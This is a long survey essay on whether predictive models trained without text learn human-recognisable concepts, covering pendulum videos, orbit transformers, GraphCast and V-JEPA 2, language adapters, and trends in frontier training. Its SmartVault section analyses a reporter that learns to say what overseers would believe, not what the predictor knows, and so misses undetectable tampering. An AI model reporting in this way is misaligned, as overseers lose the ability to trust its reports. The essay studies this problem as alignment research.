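This law is just as simple, and anyone who knows u and v can forecast the pendulum perfectly. The angle is (u + v)/2. But neither u nor v is an angle or a speed, and a person who saw only a graph of u might not recognise it.

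More generally, suppose F maps the current state s to the next one, and let z = g(s), where g is any reversible function. The next value of z is g(F(g⁻¹(z))), so s and z give the same forecasts, as the plain and scrambled codes for the diamond did. Training a network to forecast accurately therefore doesn't favour θ and ω over z.

### Counting the variables in a double pendulum

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, tried to find a system's variables from video alone. One of their systems was a double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs from the end of the first. Its state has four variables: the angle and angular velocity of each arm.

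They trained a network to predict the next two frames from the current two, since a single frame doesn't show velocity. To count the variables, they treated the network's representation of each moment as a point and looked at how the points were spread out. If the points lie on a d-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within a small distance r of any point grows in proportion to rᵈ, so doubling r multiplies the count by four on a flat sheet and by 16 in four dimensions. A second network then compressed each representation into d numbers.

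The program estimated that the double pendulum had 4.7 variables (Columbia Engineering, 2022). Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, which gave the correct answer of four. Without this knowledge of physics, they would have rounded 4.7 to five. The program returned 24 variables for a video of a fireplace, but they had no correct answer to compare this with.

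The variables themselves were harder to identify. Two of the four loosely matched the angles of the arms, but the other two didn't closely match any of the velocities, energies or combinations of known quantities that the researchers tried. Restarting the program gave the same number of variables but different ones each time, as we would expect if different sets of variables work equally well for forecasting.

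The four variables still contained much of the familiar information. A five-layer network trained on 30% of the labelled data could estimate the angles from them with errors of about 10 degrees, and the angular velocities with errors of 88 and 127 degrees per second. The variables therefore partly pass the recovery test, but the rule for translating them into angles and velocities isn't short.

Small changes to training can make a predictor's variables less strange, at least in systems this simple. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) added constraints that made the variables change smoothly, and their paths became much more orderly. The method in *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) also produced variables that changed continuously, and one of them closely followed the angle of a single pendulum. This method estimated 4.02 variables for the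 double pendulum, which has four, and 6.00 for an elastic pendulum, which has six. The earlier method gave 3.52 and 4.46 on the same videos.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found signs of shortcuts in a network that predicted planetary orbits. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that a position became a pair of tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. In new solar systems, its squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the squared error from repeating the last position.

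The researchers wanted to know whether the network would use Newtonian mechanics when it learned something new. In Newton's account, a planet's state consists of its position and velocity relative to the sun, and the two masses. Their method, the inductive bias probe, tests whether a network generalises from this state:

1. Choose a random linear function of the state and use it to label 100 examples.
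2. Train a copy of the network on these examples.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other orbits.
4. Repeat this for 100 sets of examples, and measure how similar the predictions for each pair of inputs are.
5. Compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

For inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, the similarity is

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −E[(m(xᵢ) − m(xⱼ))²]

where m is the retrained copy and E is the average over the sets of examples. Two inputs with the same state have the same correct answer for every function, so a network that generalised from the state would treat them alike every time. This network often made different predictions for very similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

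Vafa and colleagues then trained the network to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the predictions for the rest were poor. For a larger set of solar systems, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Five samples gave five different formulas, including

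F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

With the oracle's predictions, the same procedure found Newton's law all five times.

The strange formulas suggest that the predictions followed no simple law, but they probably aren't what the network computes. The search could use sines and cosines, and it had to return some formula. The largest value of cos(cos(2.19m₁)) is less than twice the smallest, and it doesn't depend on distance. In the simulations, the typical distance between planet and sun ranged from 0.3 to 42 times the distance between Earth and the sun, which alone can change the force by a factor of almost 20,000.

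A second experiment suggests that such networks instead learn enough about a system's state for their original task. In the board game Othello, two different positions can have the same legal moves. Networks trained on records of games nearly always predicted legal moves, but when the researchers trained one to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

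Language models trained on human text didn't solve the orbit problem either, although that text surely included Newton's law. The researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten of its force values, without saying what the values represented. The models mostly did poorly at filling in the rest. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

### Objections to the orbit experiment

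The network may have lacked some of the information it needed. A planet's acceleration is GM/r², where M is the sun's mass, so the planet's own mass doesn't affect it. The simulations also left out the pull of planets on each other. A planet's mass therefore couldn't be inferred from its path, and even a perfect predictor could work without representing it, but both the probe's state and Newton's force formula include it.

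Unknown masses can't explain the whole failure. For our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that each planet's largest force was 1, which removes the effect of mass. When looking for formulas, they gave the network two correct force values from each test orbit, enough to work out the combined effect of the masses. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, whose motions do reveal their masses. That network still did badly on the probe, and its formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is wrong, though it does get weaker with distance.

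Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the training setup in *From Kepler to Newton*. With 7,000 bins, the network starts with unrelated representations for neighbouring positions and has to learn which are close together. A linear probe for the bins' coordinates in the original network had an r² of only 0.86, and the network can't calculate distances or forces without accurate positions. The researchers therefore trained new transformers on exact coordinates and added noise to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up.

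They also varied how many past positions the network could see. For a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly

2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r(t) is now the position at time t and a(t) is the acceleration. A network that sees only the last two positions must therefore work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that sees many positions can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve.

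| Positions the network could see | r² for force | r² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The network that was given 100 positions predicted more accurately and had learned something close to Johannes Kepler's description of orbits, which astronomers used before Newton. A network that lacks the concept a researcher tests for can therefore still have learned a different human concept.

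This reply shows that an ordinary transformer can represent force, but in an easier setting where every orbit had the same sun and time step. Liu and colleagues also used linear probes, which can't show whether the network would use force to learn a new task. The inductive bias probe is meant to show this. Liu and colleagues agree that accurate prediction alone doesn't show that a network has found the underlying law.

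### Cyclones inside GraphCast

Weather models are a harder test because they forecast the real atmosphere. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* found a dictionary item in GraphCast that tracked tropical cyclones in all the major ocean basins. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged places that are cyclones with the share of cyclone areas it flags, was 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. Other items tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which isn't in GraphCast's data. However, this match is only a correlation, and sea ice changes with the seasons.

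The researchers tested whether GraphCast uses the cyclone item by changing the item's strength at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Increasing it made the storm stronger and decreasing it made the storm weaker, while the path stayed roughly the same. Wind and pressure kept the balance that physics requires, except when the item's strength was raised by 50% and the storm grew out of control. The item therefore seems to affect the storm as a whole, as expected if it resembles the human concept of a cyclone.

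But no single item contains everything about a cyclone. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, studied 205 cyclones and measured how widely each property was spread over the dictionary. Their measure is

N = 1/Σpᵢ²

where pᵢ is item i's share of the total match with a property. If four items match equally well, N is 4. It was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the pattern of pressure and 703 for intensity, although many weak matches contribute to these numbers. When the researchers trained five dictionaries from different random starting points, the best item's typical F1 score for position ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. The items changed, but the properties were spread over several items each time. Information about cyclones is clearly present, but the division into items depends partly on the tool.

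In deeper layers, the item that best matched a cyclone's current position was an even better match for its position six hours later. We would expect this from a network that gradually turns the present weather into a forecast.

### Altering storms, and an item tied to the mesh

In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) changed items associated with two processes that strengthen cyclones: rising moist air (convection) and rotation near the surface. A cyclone's central pressure falls as it strengthens. Across seven storms, resetting the convection item to its normal, storm-free level reduced this fall by a median of 2.5 hectopascals, and resetting the rotation item reduced it by 3.0. Resetting other items that were active equally often reduced it by less than 0.1.

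GraphCast usually underestimates how fast cyclones strengthen, so the researchers also tried amplifying the convection and rotation items. Amplifying the convection item reduced the pressure error by a median of 51%, but only with the best setting for each storm, picked after seeing the results. When they chose each storm's setting using the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hectopascals, worse than the unaltered forecast's 6.4. Amplifying the rotation item lowered the error to 2.5, but a standard statistical correction lowered it to 2.3. These changes show that the items influence the forecast, but they are much weaker evidence that the items correspond exactly to convection and rotation.

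GraphCast calculates on a mesh of 40,962 points around the globe. One of the most important items was active at the same points whatever the weather, even when the researchers rotated all the weather to other longitudes, so it didn't represent any weather. Removing it increased the error in two-day forecasts of a standard measure of pressure patterns by 19%, while removing another fixed item that covered a similar area made almost no difference.

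Gu and Last suggest that the mesh item might help carry information between regions, but a preliminary test didn't support this. Whatever its function, the item isn't an alien concept of the atmosphere. Some parts of a predictor may be hard to interpret because they relate to how the predictor itself works, so treating every uninterpretable item as an alien concept would overstate how strangely the predictor divides up the world.

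### Three weather models compared

*Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder* (Richards and Balan, 2025) trained linear probes on Aurora, another weather model. One probe told land from sea with 99.9% accuracy, but Aurora receives a land-sea map as input. Another identified the hottest 1% of conditions with 99% accuracy, but it missed about a fifth of them, and temperature is also an input. A third detected unstable air, using an index that meteorologists calculate from temperature and humidity at a few heights. All three concepts are easy to derive from the input, so these results provide little evidence about what Aurora discovered.

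Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, compared GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, which have quite different designs. For each layer, they learned a rule of the form

x_final ≈ Wx + b

to convert its representation x into the form the last layers expect. They then used the model's own output stage to turn the result into a weather map. The same W and b worked everywhere on the globe.

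All three models represented large weather patterns first and added smaller details in later layers. Their predictions of pressure patterns were good from the early layers, while their humidity predictions improved most towards the final layers. Wind and pressure were in balance at large scales throughout the layers, but came into balance at smaller scales only in later ones.

Beylich and colleagues see this as a hint that the models share an underlying representation of the atmosphere. That may be right, but all three learned from ERA5, which already combines observations with equations written by humans. The method would also miss any concept that standard weather variables can't express, because the output stage produces only those variables.

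### Agreement among models of materials

In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 scientific models, many of them interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces between them. The more accurately a model predicted energy, the more its representations of materials resembled those of the most accurate model, UMA Medium. The representations of models that take molecules as strings of text also partly resembled those of models that take the atoms' positions in space.

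This fits the argument from the structure of the world, but models can also produce similar representations because none of them has learned much about the inputs. Given unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models trained on materials produced similar representations that contained little information. Training data also mattered more than design. A version of the model MACE trained on small molecules differed from nearly all the potentials trained on materials, including a version of MACE with almost the same design.

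The evidence for convergence is also disputed. Edamadaka and colleagues found strong agreement between MACE and some versions of another potential, Orb-v3. But Shi and colleagues point out that Li and Walsh (2026) found almost no overlap between the nearest neighbours in the two families. They add that nobody has yet checked whether the trend with accuracy holds after the corrections used for vision and language models. The potentials also learn largely from simulated energies and forces, so they may agree partly because those simulations are based on the same human theory.

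### Models that see the same galaxies

Galaxies make a useful comparison because astronomers can already reconcile observations from different instruments into one physical account, as *The Platonic Universe* (2025) notes. In *Gestalt*, Smith and Sourav (2026) gave galaxy images to 22 existing models and combined their representations into one with 1,024 numbers. The combined representation beat every individual model on 19 of 21 measures of how well it predicted galaxies' shapes and physical properties, and it improved as they added more models and more varied designs. They interpret each model as a noisy view of a common structure, but the combination might also do better because the models captured different properties.

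*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026), a study of 36 models, proposes a stricter standard than whether two sets of representations place the same galaxies close together. A rule for estimating a physical quantity from one survey's representations must also work on another's. Two surveys' representations could group galaxies in the same way and still fail this test, for example if only one survey recorded wavelengths that reveal the quantity.

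## Attaching a language interface to a predictor that was not trained on text

Astronomers can search a galaxy model for quantities they have already measured, but the SmartVault's owners would rather ask their predictor questions in ordinary words. To do that, they need a language interface, an added component that connects the predictor's representations to a language model or to words. Researchers have tried four main designs on image and video models. In each, they train some networks and keep others frozen, with their weights unchanged.

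| Design | Frozen | Trained | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Image model and language model | One table of weights | Captioned pictures |
| Larger adapter with instruction tuning | Usually the image or video model | Adapter and language model | Captions, questions and answers |
| Joint training | Nothing | Image model and text model | Captioned pictures, often billions |
| Matching without pairs | Both models | Nothing, since a search finds the match | A list of category names |

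### A linear map between frozen models

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, trained as little as possible. They froze an image model and GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters that had learned only from text, and put a single table of weights W between them. One of their image models, BEIT, represents each patch of a picture as a list x of 1,024 numbers. GPT-J represents each token of its input as 4,096 numbers. The map

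p = Wx

therefore turns a patch into something GPT-J can process like a word, and W has about 4.2 million entries. The researchers adjusted W on about three million captioned pictures so that GPT-J would produce the captions.

They compared image models that had learned from different amounts of language. One test measured how often GPT-J's captions named the right animal, out of 50 kinds. In another, GPT-J answered questions about pictures after seeing four worked examples.

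| Image model | What it learned from | Right animal named | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | 59% | 40.3% |
| NF-ResNet | Category labels | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT | Filling in hidden parts of pictures | 13% | 31.7% |
| Untrained network | Nothing | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| No picture at all | | | 37.0% |

GPT-J answered questions worse with BEIT's representations than with no picture, but the representations did carry some information. The animal that GPT-J most often confused with the right one shared, on average, 62% of its listed properties, such as stripes or claws. The figures for the other two trained models were similar. BEIT seems to group animals by features such as flippers and habitat more than by species.

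Probes also found less information about exact categories in BEIT than in the other two, so this failure wasn't only a problem of translation. When Merullo and colleagues used a version of BEIT with extra training on category labels, the score on a standard captioning test rose from 22.3 to 51.0, close to CLIP's 54.9. For distinctions between similar-looking things, this supports the argument from human text. However, BEIT is an early self-supervised model, and later ones do much better.

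### Larger adapters and instruction tuning

An adapter is a network that converts one model's representations into another model's inputs. How large it needs to be depends on what else is trained. *ClipCap* (2021) connected CLIP to the language model GPT-2. A small adapter was enough when GPT-2 was trained too, but a transformer adapter worked better when GPT-2 was frozen.

Most later systems also use instruction tuning, which trains the language model on questions or requests paired with good answers. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this design to test whether an image model needs captions. They used DINOv2's method to train image models on pictures from a collection built to train CLIP-style models, but left out the captions. They then froze each image model and trained an adapter, before training the adapter and an eight-billion-parameter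 language model together.

Their largest image model, with seven billion parameters, averaged 55.2% on 16 sets of questions about pictures, compared with 54.8% for MetaCLIP, which had learned from captions, and 47.9% for the original DINOv2. The training pictures made a large difference. Models trained only on ImageNet did worse and didn't improve with size.

These image models received no text as a separate input, but their training pictures contained a great deal of it, because web images often include signs, labels and charts. In a smaller model, training only on the 1.3% of pictures with charts, tables or documents raised the score on questions about such material from 26.8% to 40.4%. A CLIP model of the same size, trained on the full set with captions, scored 36.1%.

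### V-JEPA 2 with a language model

The video encoder in *V-JEPA 2* is a better test of a predictor trained without language, although its videos may also contain some visible writing. *V-JEPA 2* compared it with other encoders by freezing each one and connecting it to the same seven-billion-parameter language model, using the same 18 million examples of pictures or videos with text.

| Frozen encoder | Trained with language | Average of seven tests | PerceptionTest | TVBench |
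|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | No | 45.7 | 67.1 | 47.6 |
| SigLIP2 | Yes | 48.1 | 72.4 | 48.7 |
| Perception Encoder | Yes | 49.1 | 72.3 | 51.6 |
| V-JEPA 2 | No | 52.3 | 72.0 | 55.9 |

V-JEPA 2 did best on every test except PerceptionTest, which covers memory, physics and other skills. Its advantage was larger on tests such as TVBench that depend on the order of events. A language model can therefore use representations from an encoder that wasn't trained on language. But the other three encoders process each frame separately, so V-JEPA 2's advantage probably comes from learning from video rather than from avoiding captions.

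The developers then used 88.5 million examples and a different language model. This system scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, 76.9% on TempCompass (which tests understanding of changes over time) and 44.5% on the MVP benchmark of paired videos. It beat the other models of its size in the comparison on five of the seven tests.

In the smaller experiment, letting the encoder change during language training raised the average from 52.3 to 54.4. This is useful for building a product, but captions and answers can then reshape the encoder, which makes the system weaker evidence about concepts learned without language.

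### Training a language model to read another network

A language model can score well on average without using all the information it receives. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, traced information about relative speed through such a system. They asked 540 three-choice questions and trained probes at several stages. They compared a system trained on ordinary captions and questions with one that also learned from altered clips.

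| Stage | Captions and questions | With altered clips added |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the frozen V-JEPA encoder | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| Probe on the adapter's output | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| Probe on the language model where it answers | 47–54% | About 96% in later layers |
| The system's own answer | 33.7% | 92.8% |

The first system's answers were no more accurate than chance, although its adapter passed most of the information to the language model. In 89% of cases, the system gave the same answer for a clip and a version of it with different timing. Captions rarely mention speed, and many questions about videos can be answered from a single frame, so using the information would have done little to improve the language model's performance in training.

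The altered clips made up only about 6% of the training examples. A program created them by reversing, mirroring, speeding up or otherwise changing public videos, so the change determined the answers. For instance, a clip of someone closing a rice cooker shows the cooker opening when played backwards.

To see why this works, write the encoder's representations of a clip and its altered copy as c + d and c − d. Here c is what the two share and d is what differs. If the system scores an answer with a weighted sum g, the scores are

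g·c + g·d and g·c − g·d

Suppose the correct answers are opposite, so the first score should be positive and the second negative. If the shared content adds 2 to both scores, and the difference adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second, the scores are 3 and 1, and the second answer is wrong. The system gets both right only when the difference outweighs the shared content, so training pushes it to rely on the difference.

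By the end of training, a system trained on the altered clips correctly answered 98.7% of questions about speed ratios it had never seen. When Kim and colleagues used SigLIP as the encoder, training on the same clips brought accuracy on these questions to only 55.7%. SigLIP processes frames separately and its representations contain much less information about speed, so better labels couldn't make up for the difference.

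V-JEPA-LM is in effect a language model trained to answer questions about another network's activations, the numbers that network produces for a particular input. Researchers also train language models to answer questions about the activations of other language models. Success at that task is weaker evidence about predictors trained on raw data, because the network being asked about has already learned from words.

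### Joint training on captions

Joint training changes the image model itself. CLIP and SigLIP train an image model and a text model together to give each picture and its caption similar representations, and mismatched pairs different ones. The trained models can classify a picture by comparing it directly with category names, which image-only models can't do without an added interface.

Fan and colleagues trained CLIP models on the same two billion pictures as their image-only models, but with captions. At two billion parameters, CLIP averaged 53.0% on their questions and the image-only model averaged 50.8%. The image-only models kept improving with size while CLIP levelled off, and those with five billion parameters or more could exceed CLIP's average.

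Joint training can produce a new predictor with more human-like concepts, but it doesn't help people interpret a predictor that already exists. It also needs captions that mention what the owners care about, and people describing the diamond on the screen can't mention a theft they haven't noticed.

### Matching without paired examples

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to connect two frozen models without showing them any picture together with its name. For each category, they averaged an image model's representations of many pictures and a language model's representations of several phrases. They then calculated the distances between categories within each model, and searched for the pairing π that minimises

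Σ l(X_ij, Y_π(i)π(j))

where X holds the distances in the image model, Y holds those in the language model, and l measures how much two distances differ. If both models place cats closer to dogs than to aeroplanes, the right pairing should have a low total.

With ten categories, there are 3,628,800 possible pairings. DINOv2 did best, matching 80% of the categories correctly on one collection of pictures and 100% on another, compared with 10% for random matching. This supports the view that the two kinds of model share some structure.

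However, people had already sorted those pictures into categories. When an automatic method sorted them instead, DINOv2 classified 51.1% of pictures correctly with one language model and 37.3% with another. Accuracy also fell with more categories. Schnaus and colleagues found accurate matches for some sets of up to about 40 categories, but they had selected categories whose distances agreed well in the two models, and making that selection requires knowing the correct pairing.

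Even if two models have identical distances, there may be more than one way to match them. Suppose cats and dogs are 1 unit apart and each is 3 units from aeroplanes. Swapping "cat" and "dog" leaves every distance unchanged, so the search cannot choose between the two pairings. Adding more categories often breaks such ties, but not always.

### The case against aligning vision and language

In October 2026, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argued that no linear map can fully align vision with language, however large the models become. Their argument starts from a basic property of linear maps. Let vᵢ be the vector for concept i in one model and wᵢ its vector in the other. A linear map from every vᵢ to the matching wᵢ exists if and only if, for all weights aᵢ,

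Σ aᵢvᵢ = 0 implies Σ aᵢwᵢ = 0

So if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the first model, it must do so in the second.

The researchers tested such relations with 15,455 analogies, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". To get a concept's vector in a vision model, they averaged over several pictures of it. The correct answer was among the ten best candidates more than 75% of the time for language models, but less than 45% for vision models.

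Gideoni and colleagues also found pairs of scenes that looked alike but had quite different captions. Two pictures of city buildings had a similarity of 0.96, where 1 means their vectors point in the same direction, but their captions, one about red buses and the other about a spire, had a similarity of only 0.44. They attribute such differences to pictures and sentences containing different information. The caption "green" doesn't give the exact shade, and neither a larger model nor a more complex adapter can recover information missing from its input.

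I think the mathematical part of this argument doesn't fully support its conclusion. A linear map from pictures to text has to preserve only the relations that hold among the pictures, but the analogy test mostly found relations that hold in text and are missing from pictures. Those relations rule out an exact linear map from text to pictures, while a language interface needs a map from pictures to text. Similarly, the differences between picture similarities and text similarities rule out maps that preserve distances, but a linear map can stretch some directions more than others. To separate the captions of the two city scenes, it would have to stretch the difference between the pictures by a factor of about 3.7.

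Their experiments on missing concepts are stronger evidence. They removed concepts such as pizza, zebra and umbrella from the paired training data of vision-language models, which combine an image model with a language model. Both component models had already learned these concepts separately.

| System | Concept detected, examples removed | Concept detected, full training data |
|---|---|---|
| Small retrieval model | 3.8% | 81.0% |
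| Small captioning model | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, seven billion parameters | 21.5% | 87.3% |

One system described a pizza as a round pie with a crust. More flexible adapters hardly helped the small captioning model. If the system's two halves had shared enough structure, training on other concepts should have let it name the ones left out of training.

The large system's higher score could mean that the problem shrinks with scale, or it could come from leaked examples, since a stricter filter roughly halved the score. The image models in these tests had learned to separate ImageNet's labelled categories, so self-supervised models might behave differently. Murphy and Brostow's rotation did carry over to categories that were not used to fit it, although it mapped directions that affect a network's output rather than whole representations.

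Gideoni and colleagues then linked poor alignment to other failures. They trained 37 vision-language models with different image models and measured alignment by shared nearest neighbours. Better-aligned models tended to do better on four tests of known weaknesses, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. The correlation was close to zero on two reasoning tests, so the pattern on the other four doesn't simply reflect which image models are better overall. But 26 of the 37 used further-trained versions of existing image models, which makes the models less independent of each other, and the researchers haven't shown that improving alignment removes the failures.

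Fan and colleagues also found evidence that alignment improves with training. Their image-only models shared more neighbours with language models as they were trained on more pictures. Gideoni and colleagues accept that partial alignment is likely, so the two studies conflict only over how far alignment can go. Partial alignment may be enough to ask a predictor about ordinary objects, but the missing-concept tests suggest that an interface can fail on concepts absent from its training examples.

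### A thousand clips and fifty tamperings

The SmartVault's owners face a severe form of this problem. Suppose they correctly label 1,000 clips by whether the diamond is in the vault. In another 50 clips, thieves have stolen the diamond and tampered with the camera so well that no person could tell. The direct translator reads the answer from the predictor's state, while the human simulator gives the answer a person would believe.

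| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 labelled clips | 1,000 right | 1,000 right |
| 50 undetectable tamperings | 50 right | 0 right |
| All 1,050 clips | 100% | 95.2% |

The owners can calculate only the first row, so their labels can't tell them which reporter they have. (These figures assume that the predictor itself is right about all 50.)

Which reporter training favours may depend on how the predictor stores the diamond's location. In the vault of 1,000 cells, reading the plain code takes a rule that adds eight numbers. Picking out one number from 1,000 takes about ten bits, so the rule takes about 80 bits. Reading the scrambled code takes 1,000 weights, or 10,000 bits at ten bits each. Suppose imitating the owners takes 2,000 bits. If training favours the shortest rule, it will produce the direct translator for the plain code and the human simulator for the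 scrambled one.

Correct labels for the 50 tamperings might not change this. Specifying which 50 of the 1,050 clips are exceptions takes fewer than 300 bits, so a human simulator with a memorised list of exceptions would take fewer than 2,300 bits, still far below the direct translator's 10,000 in the scrambled code. The simulator would get all 1,050 clips right and fail on the next tampering. Real training doesn't choose the shortest rule so strictly, but a few corrected labels may still not be enough.

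If the predictor's footage includes guards who react to what they see, the predictor may already represent what the guards believe, and a reporter could use those beliefs instead of the diamond's location. Where the interface connects to the predictor also matters, as it did for the ball that V-JEPA 2 lost track of in a closed box.

Using a language model as the interface may favour the human simulator. A language model has already learned a lot about what people conclude from what they see, but nothing comparable about the predictor's internal representations, so it would need less further training to simulate a person than to translate those representations.

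The method behind V-JEPA-LM could perhaps be adapted to penalize imitation. The owners could stage pairs of clips that look the same to people, with the diamond present in one and gone in the other, and record which is which as they set up each scene. The predictor might still distinguish the clips by the actions that came before. A human simulator would give the same answer for both clips and so get one wrong in every pair.

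This requires the owners to know how to stage a convincing theft, and real thieves might use a method the owners haven't thought of. The speed questions give some reason for hope, since the system handled ratios outside its training. But people can easily check speed in a video, and the missing-concept tests show that an interface may fail on something new without imitating anyone. If the interface is shown an unfamiliar kind of fake, it might give the nearest description it knows.

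### Many interpretations that fit the same answers

Even a reporter that always reads its answers from the predictor's state may misinterpret that state. Alignment researchers have based this objection on the idea from logic that a set of sentences can be true under many interpretations, depending on what each word refers to. Training rewards any interpretation that makes the teacher's answers true, without favoring the intended one.

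The scrambled code for the diamond had this problem because many rules fitted all 600 labels but disagreed about the hidden cells. Many rules can likewise fit all 1,000 labelled clips but disagree about the tampered ones, if the predictor represents each clip with enough numbers. There are 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) possible patterns of answers on the tampered clips, and the direct translator and the human simulator give only two of them.

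In an extreme case, a reporter could work out what the teacher would say, then construct a meaning for "diamond" that makes that answer true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in a standard formal language has some interpretation that makes them all true. Requiring a reporter to supply an interpretation therefore gives little protection against this by itself.

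More questions would narrow the choice of interpretation. A rule that tracks the lighting instead of the diamond should fail when the lights change, and a preference for short rules would exclude most rules that fit the answers by accident. Some wrong interpretations may still remain, possibly including the human simulator. Researchers could also test an interpretation without relying on the teacher's answers, by changing the numbers that supposedly represent the diamond and checking whether the predicted footage changes as it should, including in later frames where a missing diamond would become visible.

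Another proposal is to train the reporter on the judgments of researchers who have studied the predictor's internal workings. The researchers could track how its concepts form during training, while the network is still simple enough to understand. The reporter would then have to use the predictor's structure, but it would also learn to repeat the researchers' mistakes.

Some questions may not have a single intended answer outside familiar cases. If a surgical robot turned a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules, every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original. Labels from ordinary dogs and diamonds don't show which changes matter, since that depends on what people value about each. A reporter could answer "unclear" in such cases, but it would first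 have to detect them.

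## Whether frontier systems will be trained mainly on non-text data

In late 2026, text and code are clearly still central to training the leading AI systems, although developers disclose only part of how they train them. The difficulty of building a reliable reporter would matter most if these systems were instead predictors that had learned without text.

### How laboratories train the leading systems

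Reinforcement learning follows pretraining, the long stage of next-token prediction. The model attempts tasks, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

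OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the various methods of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining. He therefore proposes tracking how well models predict, using the loss

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the correct token xᵢ after seeing the earlier ones. If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39)/2, or 1.04.

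OpenAI measured this loss for 13 models on code from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. The test set was small, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the trend is an artefact of the measurement. Still, OpenAI's models are evidently getting better at predicting code, and in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) expects the big laboratories to keep investing in pretraining.

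Reinforcement learning also accounts for much of what these systems can do. A Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives figures for four older OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason through problems. Both scored higher than GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 was the better predictor. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

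Laboratories disclose less about other media. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to a Korean account, *EU AI Act가 요구한 Gemini 3, Gemma 4의 학습 데이터 요약* (2026), Google reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video for Gemini 3 and Gemma 4. These are the highest ranges on the summary form, and Google didn't name any datasets.

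We can't work out the share of video from these figures, partly because the share depends on how a developer converts video into tokens. At 576 tokens per frame, a million hours of video comes to about 2.1 trillion tokens at one frame a second, or about 0.4 trillion at one frame every five seconds. Both amounts are much less than 10 trillion, but the true totals for both text and video could be far larger.

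Many summaries are also missing. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists models whose summaries its compilers couldn't find, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra, the video generator Veo 3.1 and the robot model Gemini Robotics 1.5. The share of non-text data would be especially interesting for the last two.

### Reasons to expect a shift

Developers may run short of text. Villalobos and colleagues projected in 2024 that training will use up the stock of public human text within about a decade, a projection that Hwang and colleagues cite in their paper on training a language model further on raw video. Repeating the same text helps little after a few passes, and training repeatedly on model-written text can make later models worse. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's video is equivalent to about 1,350 trillion text tokens, or 2.6 times the indexed web.

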